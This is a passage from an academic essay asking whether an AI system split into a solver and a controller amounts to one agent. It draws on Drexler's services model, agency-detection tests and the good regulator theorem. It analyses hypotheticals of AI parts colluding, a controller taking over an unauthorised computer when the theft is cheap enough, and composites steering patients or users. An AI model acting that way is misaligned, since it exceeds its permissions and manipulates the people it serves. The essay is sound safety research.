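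The composite can't know facts that its parts' combined information leaves open. If neither part has any information about who reads the answers, the composite doesn't know who reads them, even in the distributed sense. Halpern and Moses also count only true things as knowledge, so if the scheduler's rule is out of date, combining it with the controller's count produces a mistake about the system.

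Critics can therefore show more easily that the composite is an agent than that it has full self-knowledge. In the running example, they can establish thin agency from the controller's choices alone. To establish full self-knowledge, they would have to examine a particular system and find out what each part knows, whether anything in the solver's data identifies the system, and which messages can reach the part that makes the choices.

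## The case that a system of AI services need not be one agent

Critics of the divided design count the solver and controller as one agent. The engineer Eric Drexler thinks safety researchers are far too quick to treat a system of parts as a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a future in which AI becomes superhuman at almost every task without anyone building a single superhuman agent. He also argued that a system can consist entirely of rational agents without being one itself.

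### General ability from limited services

In Drexler's *services model*, also called comprehensive AI services, each service performs a particular task, such as translating a text, designing an engine part or predicting whether people will approve of a plan. The task is *bounded*, meaning it has a limited scope and an end. Some services build other services, so people can have new ones developed when they need them. Drexler equates general intelligence with this ability to develop whatever capability is needed. The collection as a whole is general in this sense, but no single service has to be.

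In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), Scott Alexander explains the idea with a future Google Translate that translates better than any human. It can handle multilingual puns, but it does not want to take over the world, or even to become better at translating.

Drexler's model includes agents as one kind of product among many, and he calls self-driving cars agents. He objects to the assumption that very capable AI must be a single autonomous agent that keeps modifying itself.

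### From rational parts to a circular vote

Chapter 6 of the report makes the argument about composites. Drexler starts by granting that each service may be a rational agent by the standard of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that if an agent's preferences meet a few conditions, we can give every outcome $x$ a number $u(x)$, its *utility*, so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility:

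$$L \succeq M \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \sum_x p_L(x)\,u(x) \;\ge\; \sum_x p_M(x)\,u(x)$$

Here $L$ and $M$ are two options, $L \succeq M$ means that the agent likes $L$ at least as much as $M$, and $p_L(x)$ is the probability that $L$ leads to outcome $x$. One of the conditions is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

Drexler points out that this standard requires little, since a program that never does anything meets it, and so does one that acts only once. The standard also doesn't limit how much knowledge a service can have. A better understanding of the world improves a translation service's work without giving the service wider aims. Drexler supports this with philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If that is right, a very intelligent system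 can have a very small goal, such as finishing one translation.

Drexler notes that there is no standard way to add up the utilities of such agents, and that game theory shows rational agents can end up with a result they all like less than another they could have had. He considers some conflict between agents useful, since a client may want one service to propose a plan and a rival service to criticize it.

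A well-known voting example makes the point about utility concrete. Suppose three services vote on plans A, B and C.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | A | B | C |
| Service 2 | B | C | A |
| Service 3 | C | A | B |

Each service has consistent preferences. But a majority prefers A to B (services 1 and 3), B to C (services 1 and 2), and C to A (services 2 and 3). A utility function for the whole system would need $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$, which is impossible.

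The result then depends on the order of the votes. If the services first choose between A and B and then compare the winner with C, they end up with C. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with C and A leads to B.

This proves that a system of rational agents *need not* maximize a utility function, but not that such systems never do. If service 3 ranked the plans A, C, B, the majority would prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, which is not circular. Drexler makes a stronger claim in his summary, that systems of competing services "cannot usefully be regarded as unitary agents", and the voting example is not enough to establish it.

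A system can also lack a utility function and still be an agent in the weaker sense used here. Suppose the services vote on A and B first and therefore choose C. Service 2 then learns that A has much better consequences than it believed, and moves A to the top of its ranking. Now A beats B unanimously and beats C by two votes to one, so the system chooses A. Its choice has changed in response to information about consequences, as the definition of a goal-directed agent requires. Drexler's argument is much stronger against the claim that the system is a single utility maximizer.

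He calls another objection more fundamental. Someone dealing with several agents can choose which one to talk to, and can ask a service what is wrong with its competitor's proposal. If we model the group as one entity, we ignore these separate channels. The channels matter a great deal to people who want to supervise the group, but we learn less from them about how the group behaves when nobody intervenes. Outsiders can talk to the departments of a company separately too, and List still counts the company as an agent.

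### What carries over to a single controller

The voting argument needs several parties whose preferences all affect the final choice, but in the running example only the controller's preferences do. The controller values zero, one and two extra passes at 0.60, 0.70 and 0.68, and a ranking based on one number per option can't be cyclic. The composite therefore maximizes expected utility, with a utility of 1 for a right answer minus 0.05 for each pass.

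Adding more solvers doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the three services in the table are solvers that vote on the plans, and the controller decides the order of the votes. To get plan A, the controller can hold the vote between B and C first, and A will win. The controller can get any of the three plans chosen this way, even though the system looks like a committee.

A system built from components can still be an agent, as Drexler's examples show. He describes a self-driving car with separate components for vision, planning and speech, and he considers such cars agents. But his structural point applies to the solver and controller, because engineers can query the solver without going through the controller, or replace the controller with a fixed rule.

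Drexler argues separately that engineers can make it very hard for the parts of a system to collude, even when nobody fully trusts those parts. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he republished the argument in January 2025, lists six conditions that tend to disrupt collusion. A solver with one controller meets only some of them.

| Condition that disrupts collusion | Does a solver with one controller meet it? |
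|---|---|
| Many actors | No, there are only two |
| Collusion fails unless everyone joins | Probably, since each part needs the other |
| Actors with different histories or opposed objectives | Only if engineers develop them that way |
| Limited communication | Yes, if the interface is narrow |
| One-off decisions and little view of what others do | No, the controller observes pass after pass |
| No shared knowledge of the situation | Depends on the training data and the logs |

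The parts of a larger system can also be much less diverse than Drexler's argument requires, as when engineers adapt the same language model to serve as solver, controller and critic. He also relies on the fact that a fixed function can't negotiate or adapt to another agent's purpose. This fits a solver that answers each question from scratch, but it fits less well if the solver receives a growing record of its exchanges with the controller, because its later answers can then depend on how the controller responded to earlier ones.

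### Three limits that remain

Without the voting argument, and with the collusion argument weakened, the defence of a single controller has to rely on limits to what the controller does, and Drexler's model includes three.

The controller in the running example has a bounded task, because it gets its value from one answer and nothing that happens after the release can add to that value. A controller rewarded for the number of right answers the system gives over the next fifty years would have a reason to keep itself running and to acquire more computers. Drexler argues that bounded tasks needn't give a system such *convergent instrumental goals*, which help with almost any long-term aim.

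A bounded task isn't sufficient, though. At 0.75, a guaranteed right answer would be worth another 0.25 to the controller. If it had the option of taking over another company's computer, which would guarantee a right answer at a cost of 0.10, the sum would be

$$1.00 - 0.75 - 0.10 = +0.15$$

and it would take over the computer. The small task limits what the controller can gain, but a cheap enough theft would still be worthwhile. Drexler's answer is to include costs for off-task effects and for using resources. For example, if engineers set the penalty for using an unauthorised computer at 5, the controller won't do it. They have to think of the penalty first, or leave the option out altogether.

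Engineers can limit the controller's resources to, say, ten passes and an hour of computing. This helps even if they set its values wrongly. For example, a controller with no deduction for passes would continue as long as another pass might improve the answer, but the limit would still stop it after the tenth.

In the services model, a service doesn't have to try to improve itself, because other services do that. Engineers could likewise train the solver and controller separately and freeze both before use. Training the pair together on one reward would remove the protection that separate training gives. Jørgensen and colleagues' proof about pairs of learning components is a reason for caution about joint training.

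An undivided program could also have a small task, a computing budget and frozen parameters, and all three limits would be just as useful there. Dividing the system doesn't supply these limits, though it may make them easier to check and enforce.

### Whether the controller's task can stay small

AI safety researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler and then published his objections in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). One objection applies directly to controllers. Even if engineers have many safe, bounded modules, someone or something must combine them to carry out new tasks. Ngo expects that an *overseer* service trained to do this for arbitrary tasks would need superhuman planning ability and broad knowledge of the world. It would also have to follow long, complicated plans, so it couldn't be trained only on short tasks with a clear end. If such an overseer had goals of its own, it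 could use all the modules to pursue them.

Ngo guesses that Drexler would reply that the overseer could also be built from bounded services. They would then disagree about whether such a system could compete with one that isn't split up. Ngo doubts it could, because many tasks don't divide neatly. He gives the example of writing his comments, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote. He couldn't see how to split that work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays.

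Ngo does not object to modular systems as such. He thinks that a system in which people must specify, or even understand, what each module does will perform much worse than one that learns its own internal organisation. But the services model needs each service to have a specific, known task. Otherwise, Ngo points out, we could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would be as dangerous as any other agent. Similarly, calling one part of a solver-controller system the controller provides no safety if training has given that part some other function that nobody has identified.

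The best defense of the divided design is that the controller in the running example is much less powerful than Ngo's overseer. It decides whether to order another pass but can't assemble modules into a plan. This defense weakens as engineers have the controller choose among solvers, write their instructions and keep a project going for weeks.

Alexander raised a similar issue about thinking in 2019. People and animals constantly direct their own attention to serve their goals, such as when they decide which book to read, whose advice to ask for or which part of a problem to look at first. Alexander wondered whether AI could go on solving hard problems without doing this in an agent-like way, or whether systems that direct their own attention would eventually do better.

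An external controller could answer Alexander's question, because it directs the solver's attention from outside. Russell and Wefald's Othello program directed its own search, but it had no goals beyond the game. So directing attention seems to require choosing computations for a purpose, but the purpose can be very narrow. Alexander's examples also include asking people for advice, which affects the world outside the computer. A controller that can email experts has to consider how they will react, so its task goes beyond managing computations.

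He was also unsure whether services are easier to train than agents. Training in simulated worlds resembles the evolution that produced humans, so it might produce agent-like drives. Drexler argues in his report that learning human-like skills doesn't entail acquiring human-like goals, and that developers could transfer useful skills from a risky system to a more limited one. The distinction is reasonable, but developers would still have to check that they hadn't transferred the goals along with the skills.

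A generally sympathetic reviewer of the report said memory created another difficulty. Software that waits for a command, carries it out and returns to its previous state clearly has a narrow task, unlike a program designed to maximize a company's share price. If the first kind of software has to remember things between commands, it is harder to tell whether its task is narrow. The reviewer still expected machine-learning developers to agree on the cases that matter.

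The controller in the running example may need memory, because statistics from past runs are the obvious source for its estimate of how often a pass repairs a wrong answer. Engineers could limit this memory by updating the statistics between runs and wiping everything else. This fits Drexler's advice to apply fixed models to a series of problems without carrying over memory of earlier ones. But a controller for a month-long project has to retain information from one day to the next, so engineers would need some other way to keep its aims narrow.

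### Drexler's concession and his later writing

In section 14.8 of the report, Drexler warned that services working together might develop unintended and risky agent-like behaviour. He wrote that "there is no bright line between agents and non-agents", and that the conditions for avoiding such behaviour need further study. He wanted some researchers to work out how to design stable and transparent systems, and others to study what an accidental agent would look like. His warning also applies to the solver and controller, since calling them services doesn't establish that together they aren't an agent.

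Drexler expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, criticises it for neglecting *foundation models*, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A comment titled *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* adds that copies of such a model share the same memories and receive the same upgrades. By contrast, Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, credits Drexler with anticipating that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of improving services. Both assessments can be right, since many services may depend on very few models.

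Drexler reconsidered his report in 2023. He thought its abstract model still fitted reality quite well, and that a system of services still wasn't equivalent to a utility maximizer. But he found language models far from reassuring, because they can imitate many kinds of people and so could readily act out the worst sort of agent, whether or not any theory of rationality requires it. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. In the divided design, a controller built from a language model might therefore behave as if it had long-term aims, even though engineers gave it only a small task.

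In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) calls this kind of risk *contingent agency* and distinguishes it from the drives that evolution built into animals. Contingent agency comes from particular conditions, such as imitation of human behaviour, some kinds of reinforcement learning, designs that maintain goals over time, or economic pressure. He thinks engineers and governments can do something about these conditions, whereas drives inherent in intelligence would be much harder to counter. He says his approach reduces risk without eliminating it. He also says he hasn't yet explained how to avoid a range of pathways to problematic agency, so the question he left open in section 14.8 was still open nearly seven years later.

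Drexler's recent work also gives central coordination a bigger role. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (June 2025) describes models that direct specialised agents, which is closer to a solver with a controller than to three services voting. To address the problem of a powerful coordinator, he would keep the most important choices away from it. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a synthesis of his newsletter articles, competing AI systems propose plans, and people choose among them with the help of AI advisers. Specialised systems then carry out bounded parts of the chosen plan while others monitor the results. He compares this to a space programme, in which "no unified agent controls the whole" but spacecraft still reach the Moon.

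A solver with one controller can fit into this scheme if the controller manages only the computing and people decide what to do with the answers. The people then provide the independent choice that the pair lacks. If engineers let the controller choose the plan and carry it out, they give it the job that Drexler reserves for people, and his argument no longer applies.

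## Which tests decide whether two parts make an agent

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes List's account of agency as the most systematic recent one for groups. That account depends on what a system represents and what motivates it, and both can be hard to find in a large neural network. Some researchers have therefore proposed behavioural tests, in which they change something about a system's surroundings and check whether it responds as an agent would.

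### A mouse, a thermostat and a frozen policy

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit is an agent because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

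Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

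and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30, so it goes right. Now the experimenters move the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1. The two chances trade places, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. It also goes left if the cheese stays put but the ice gets so bad that it slips to the wrong side 75% of the time.

A further experiment can distinguish what the mouse values from what it uses as a means. If the experimenters give the mouse the same chance of cheese wherever it ends up, it stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned such experiments into an algorithm that finds the decisions and goals in a causal model. According to the abstract of the journal version, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, the algorithm works "given a set of variables and under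 certain assumptions". One of these assumptions is that agents always choose the best option available to them.

The mouse has to be able to find out about the change, for example through repeated trials, and many machines can't do this. Suppose an engineer alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat fails the test. Designers who knew about the altered heater would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most policies that come from reinforcement learning. After training, the policy is frozen and generally won't adapt, so it is not an agent, but the policy together with its training process is. They consider this important because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from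 the process that creates them.

The controller with the fixed rule "run one extra pass, then stop" resembles the thermostat. If engineers swapped in a solver whose extra passes spoil more answers than they fix, the controller would still trigger the extra pass. Critics can call the system an agent if they include the engineers, who would have written a different rule for that solver, but then they also have to call a thermostat and its designers an agent. They have a better case for including an automated training process, especially one that keeps running while people use the system.

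The test's implications are less clear for a controller that calculates. When the controller in the running example learns that another pass would raise the probability of a right answer only to 0.62, it stops. We could call this a change of policy, from "continue at 0.60" to "stop at 0.60", in response to news about how passes work. We could also say that the policy was always "continue if the expected gain exceeds 0.05" and that the new estimate was just another input. The controller passes the test under the first description and fails it under the second, although its behaviour is the same.

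MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) raise this as a general objection in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Someone has to tell the algorithm which variables describe *mechanisms*, meaning how other variables depend on their causes, and nothing determines the labels. They give two models of a mouse with essentially the same causal structure, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the model with labelled mechanisms. Ryan Carey had touched on the issue in a comment on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), writing that the idea works well for models whose variables divide neatly into mechanisms and non-mechanisms. The definition of a goal-directed agent used here avoids the problem for the running example because it refers to choices instead of policies, and the controller's choice changes under either description.

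This also limits how much freezing can achieve. A language model with frozen weights can still respond to news about consequences. If it reads in its instructions that the heater now cools the room, it can choose differently.

### When one agent is a good model of two

The mouse test looks for agents in a model that somebody has already divided into variables. Whether two agents amount to a single larger one is another question, and Jørgensen and colleagues treat it as a question about prediction. They start with a detailed model that includes every part and a simpler model that replaces the parts with one agent. They also need a translation between the two, which covers both the values of the variables and the changes an experimenter might make. The group is a collective agent if the simpler model correctly predicts how the group responds to those changes:

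$$P_{\text{parts}}\big(\tau(V)\,\big|\,\text{change } y\big) \;=\; P_{\text{one agent}}\big(V^{*}\,\big|\,\text{change } \omega(y)\big)$$

Here $V$ stands for the variables of the detailed model and $V^{*}$ for those of the simpler one. The function $\tau$ translates values and $\omega$ translates changes. The equation must hold for every change that the translation covers, and when the experimenter changes nothing. Unlike many philosophical accounts of group agency, this one doesn't require the members to have any picture of one another.

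Their main example is the *actor-critic* method, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses those predictions to choose an action. Suppose the world ends up in either state 0, which gives a reward of 0, or state 1, which gives a reward of 1. Action A leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action B with probability 0.7.

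The critic's only aim is accuracy. Its penalty is the square of its error, so it does best by reporting the average reward of each action:

$$q_A = 0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.2 \qquad\qquad q_B = 0.3 \times 0 + 0.7 \times 1 = 0.7$$

The actor's only aim is a high report, so it takes action B. We can change the environment and compare the pair with a single agent that maximizes reward.

| Change | Critic's reports for A and B | Actor's choice | Choice of a single reward-maximizer |
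|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 and 0.7 | B | B |
| Swap the two probabilities | 0.7 and 0.2 | A | A |
| Keep the probabilities, but reward state 0 instead of state 1 | 0.8 and 0.3 | A | A |

The match is not a coincidence. If action $a$ leads to state 1 with probability $s_a$, and the rewards in the two states are $r_0$ and $r_1$, the critic reports

$$q_a = (1 - s_a)\,r_0 + s_a\,r_1$$

which is the expected reward that a single agent would calculate for that action. Choosing the action with the highest report is therefore the same as choosing the one with the highest expected reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the one-agent model meets their condition in this case. The pair acts as a reward-maximizer although neither the actor nor the critic has reward as its aim.

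### The incentive that a part-by-part check misses

Researchers often use causal diagrams to work out what an AI system has an incentive to influence. Under a standard rule, a single agent can have an incentive to control something only if that thing lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to its goal. The rule works for the one-agent model, in which the action affects the state and the state affects the reward, so the agent has an incentive to influence the state.

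Under the rule, neither part has such an incentive. The actor can influence the state but has no reason to, because its choice determines which of the critic's reports counts, and the state plays no role in that. If we hold the reports at 0.2 and 0.7 and swap the probabilities, the actor still takes action B. The critic has to keep track of the state because its accuracy depends on it, but its reports don't affect the state if we hold the actor's choice fixed. Yet the pair steers towards state 1 whenever that state has the higher payoff.

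Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised this kind of problem privately in 2019. He described a seemingly reasonable diagram of an actor-critic system in which only the critic is an agent. Someone using that diagram would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward. Kenton and colleagues replied that the correct diagram has two agents, so the single-agent rule doesn't apply to it. They also offered the one-agent diagram as an accurate but coarser description. Jørgensen and colleagues explained why that description is accurate, which Kenton and colleagues had not done.

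A similar problem arises in a proposal to make recommendation systems safer. Such a system may push people towards extreme views because this makes their clicks easier to predict. As a safeguard, some researchers proposed rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually train such a model on past users' clicks. If people's opinions responded differently to the recommended content, the model's predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. The system would then be adapting to its influence on people's opinions, which the safeguard was supposed to prevent.

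These examples weaken the best argument for the divided design, which is that neither part has enough information to choose an answer for its effect on readers. Even if that is true of each part, the actor-critic case shows that the two together might still choose answers that way.

### The solver and controller as critic and actor

In the worrying comparison, the solver is the critic and the controller is the actor. For example, a controller might have two draft replies to a patient, one blunt and one friendly. It queries the solver for the probability that the patient will follow the advice in each, and gets 0.2 for the blunt reply and 0.7 for the friendly one. If engineers built the controller to release the draft with the highest forecast, it releases the friendly one. Together the two parts maximize the patient's compliance, even though the solver optimizes only for accurate forecasts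 and the controller only for a high forecast.

The comparison doesn't fit the running example as well, because the solver produces answers but doesn't forecast what will follow from the controller's choices. The controller has the forecasts of 0.60 and 0.75 and makes the choice, so it is both actor and critic, and the solver is part of the world the controller acts on.

The actor-critic proof also assumes that the critic keeps up with changes in the world. Suppose engineers freeze the solver, and its input doesn't mention that patients now respond better to bluntness. The solver still reports 0.2 for the blunt reply and 0.7 for the friendly one, although the true figures are reversed. The controller releases the friendly reply, and patients comply 20% of the time instead of 70%. A model that treats the pair as one agent would wrongly predict a switch to the blunt reply.

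Engineers can also intervene on the parts separately. In the actor-critic case, if an engineer overwrites the critic's reports with 0.9 for action A and 0.1 for action B, the actor takes action A and the average reward falls from 0.7 to 0.2. The one-agent model leaves out the critic, so it can't represent this change, and the proof doesn't cover it. The pair can therefore be one agent with respect to changes in the outside world and still let engineers intervene in a way that a single agent wouldn't. Drexler was therefore right that we lose something useful if we ignore the separate channels, even where the one-agent model predicts behaviour perfectly.

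Real pairs may also fail to learn what the proof assumes. The critic's penalty depends only on the action the actor takes. Suppose the critic reports 0.2 for action A and 0.1 for action B, so the actor takes A. If the average reward is 0.2 as predicted, the critic receives no penalty, even if its estimate for B is badly wrong. Likewise, a controller that never orders a second pass could keep underestimating the value of one. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models describe settled outcomes, not the learning that leads to them, and that learning agents can cycle without settling.

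### What rules out a collective agent, and what doesn't

Supporters of the divided design can cite another result from the same work. By Proposition 16, parts whose policies stay the same whatever happens to the rest of the system can't form a *non-trivial* agent, which is one whose policy differs between at least two circumstances.

The proof starts from the proposition's assumption that an experimenter could produce any circumstance in the one-agent model by changing something in the detailed model. Since the parts never respond to such changes, they treat any given observation the same way in every circumstance. The policy in the one-agent model must therefore also be the same in every circumstance.

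This requires a translation that keeps different observations apart. For example, a frozen pair might run an extra pass on hard problems and none on easy ones, while a one-agent model of the pair records only "a problem". If the share of hard problems rises from 20% to 80%, so does the share of problems that get an extra pass. In the one-agent model, this looks like a new policy, although neither part has changed. The apparent change disappears once the model records how hard each problem is.

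The proposition is a reason to freeze both the solver and the controller, but supporters shouldn't rely on it too heavily. It covers policies, and a frozen controller can make very different choices by applying the same policy to new estimates. Suppose a frozen language model reads its instructions, plans for weeks and changes its plans when it gets bad news. Most people who worry about AI agents would worry about this model, but by the same reasoning it wouldn't count as a non-trivial agent if everything it reads counts as an observation. Jørgensen and colleagues present the result as a first example of a theorem that rules out collective agency, and hope for a more complete theory.

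Two parts can have the same goal without forming one agent, as another example in the same work shows. In it, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive the same payoff.

| | The other chooses 0 | The other chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 and 1. Two separate agents can also settle on 0 and 0, because if either switched alone, the payoff would drop from 1 to 0. The detailed model then has two possible outcomes and the one-agent model has only one, so the test fails. The test succeeds if each agent correctly assumes that the other will adapt, because both then choose 1.

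A solver and a controller trained on one shared reward could have the same problem. The controller might never order long passes because the solver wastes them, and the solver might never learn to use them because it never gets any. Both would do better if they changed together, but neither gains by changing alone. So a shared goal is not enough for collective agency, and the actor and critic show that it isn't necessary either.

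The algorithm from *Discovering Agents* gives a different answer when the parts share a goal. Kenton and colleagues applied it to a human and a robot assistant with the same goal, and it assigned all their decisions to a single agent. They regard this as a mistake and hope to correct it. Until someone does, a critic shouldn't rely on the algorithm to show that a jointly trained solver and controller are one agent.

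### A vote that behaves like one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also tried their test on a simulation of five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and are harmed by the world's total pollution. The experimenters changed the citizens' preferences, much as taxes or campaigns might, then tested whether each country responded like a single agent with simple preferences of its own.

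The comparison covered three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule (VCG), citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting each citizen's best strategy, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under the random dictator rule, a lottery picks one citizen, who decides for everybody.

A neural network learned to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. The experimenters trained it on 1,000 sets of changes and tested it on 500 others. Their baseline was the error from predicting that pollution would stay at its original level.

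| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result mainly checks the method, because under that rule each country provably behaves exactly like a single agent. The remaining error comes from imperfect learning. The random dictator result is also unsurprising, since the outcome depends on a lottery that can't be predicted from the citizens' preferences. The median voting result is more interesting because nobody had a proof for that rule.

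At first sight, the result for median voting counts against Drexler, who claimed that systems of competing services can't usefully be regarded as unitary agents. But it is weaker evidence than the 88.6% suggests. In the one-agent model, a country's pollution is

$$q_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{2} - \delta_c\, Q$$

where $Q$ is the world total, $\alpha_c$ is how much the country values its own pollution, and $\delta_c$ is how much it minds the total, both relative to how quickly its benefits level off. For any five pollution levels, there are five values of $\alpha_c$ that produce them, and the network could set those values using information about every citizen. A flexible enough network could therefore fit any voting rule with a predictable outcome, however little the countries resembled agents.

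A harder test would restrict the translation, for instance by letting a country's preferences depend only on its own citizens. Jørgensen and colleagues say the right restrictions depend on the context, and they describe the simulation as a proof of concept that favors simplicity over realism. They suggest applying the framework to groups of language models, such as two models debating under human supervision, but leave that to future work.

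### Degrees of goal-directedness

Any behaviour looks goal-directed if we may choose the goal afterwards, and a neural network that can fit almost any voting rule is one case of this wider problem. Similarly, a controller that stops immediately on every problem perfectly pursues the goal of stopping immediately. Jørgensen and colleagues mention an even emptier case, a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. Everything maximizes this function, including a rock, so it predicts nothing about behaviour. Their requirement that a non-trivial agent's policy must change in some circumstances is meant to exclude this case.

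MacDermott and colleagues address the problem with a graded measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. For the chosen goal, they construct a range of predictions, one for every level of success from the worst possible to the best, with aimless behaviour in between. Each prediction is as random as it can be for its level of success, so it builds in no other assumptions. The score uses whichever prediction fits best. For one decision between $n$ options, it is

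$$\text{MEG} = \max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(\text{choice})\big] - \ln\frac{1}{n}$$

where $p$ ranges over those predictions and the average is over what the system actually does.

In their version of the mouse example, the mouse can tell whether the cheese is on the left or the right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, its score is

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

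A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A system that can't affect the outcome in question also scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 too, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such behaviour a negative score instead.

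Success at an easy task is weak evidence of a goal, so the measure scores it lower. In one experiment, a program had to cross a small grid to a goal area while avoiding a cliff. As the goal area grew from one square to four, the score of the best policy for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies would have done well. When the experimenters instead used the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The program always went to the nearest goal squares, so it behaved as if it had a narrower goal.

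The measure can rank controllers in the opposite order from the mouse test. On a set of problems where an extra pass is always worth +0.10, the fixed rule "run one extra pass, then stop" scores 0.69 for the goal of right answers with little computation. A controller that estimates the value of each pass and makes the right choice 95% of the time scores only 0.49. Yet only the estimating controller would respond if passes stopped being useful. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the conditions in which it is applied, and they suggest also applying it under experimental changes. If some of the first answers were already right with probability 0.96, the fixed rule would waste a pass on each of those problems and its score would fall.

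The graded measure alone still allows trivial goals. If the range of goals is broad enough, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend measuring goals that concern something other than the system's own actions, and mention penalizing complicated goals as an alternative. They say it wouldn't be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. For a solver and controller, testers should likewise use goals that concern whether the answers are right, or what readers do with them, rather than the text itself.

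The opposite mistake is to leave out the outcome that matters. A composite that steers its readers could get a low score if the testers measure only accuracy, so a low score doesn't rule out a goal. Kenton and colleagues describe a related effect in their method. If the true goal is missing from the model, the algorithm labels the causes of that goal as goals.

MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that makes long-term goals somewhat easier to find. If a composite can affect what readers do next year only through how they react this week, its goal-directedness score for this week's reactions must be at least as high as its score for next year's behaviour. Testers can therefore look for signs of a long-term goal without waiting a year, if they think to measure the reactions.

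### Definitions that ask for more

All these tests require little of an agent, and some rival definitions require much more. Kenton and colleagues list several, including one from a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo that requires self-awareness, planning, choosing actions for their consequences, large-scale goals, coherence and flexibility. They note that this is a much stronger kind of agency than the one they are testing for, and that each requirement is open to interpretation.

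The controller in the running example chooses actions for their consequences, but it would fall well short of Ngo's standard because its goal extends no further than one answer and it plans only one pass ahead. The choice of definition also affects what removing self-knowledge can achieve. The mouse needs no self-model to pass its test, and neither does a solver with a controller, so making the solver self-ignorant doesn't stop the pair from being an agent in the thin sense. Ngo's definition includes self-awareness, so a critic who uses it must show that the pair has the relevant self-knowledge to establish that it is an agent.

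## How much the controller must know, and how large it grows in practice

Whether the pair has the self-knowledge that critics attribute to it depends largely on how much the controller has to know about the solver. In the running example, the controller needs only a few numbers. But the argument that Nelson and Narens borrowed from Conant and Ashby seems to imply that it needs far more. People usually quote the argument as the slogan "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." If a good controller had to contain a working copy of the solver, it couldn't be much smaller than the solver, and engineers couldn't build one that was small and readable.

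### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a system that can be in various states, each with a fixed probability. A regulator responds to each state with an action, which it may choose at random, and the state and the action together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if the outcomes vary as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measured this by the entropy

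$$H(Z) = -\sum_{z} p(z)\,\log p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of outcome $z$. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same.

A made-up controller shows how the proof works. Suppose the solver is stuck half the time and nearly done the other half. Another pass rescues a stuck solver but spoils a nearly finished answer.

| Solver's state | Controller orders another pass | Controller releases the answer |
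|---|---|---|
| Stuck | right | wrong |
| Nearly done | wrong | right |

If the controller always releases a nearly finished answer but tosses a coin when the solver is stuck, 75% of the answers are right and the entropy is 0.81 bits. If it always orders another pass for a stuck solver, every answer is right and the entropy falls to zero. More generally, Conant and Ashby prove that whenever one state leads to two different outcomes, the regulator can lower the entropy by favouring the outcome that is already more common overall.

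In an optimal regulator, each state of the system therefore leads to a single outcome. If several actions produce that outcome, the regulator may pick among them at random, but the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in a given state. Its actions are then a function of the system's states, $r = h(s)$, and "model" in the theorem means only this function.

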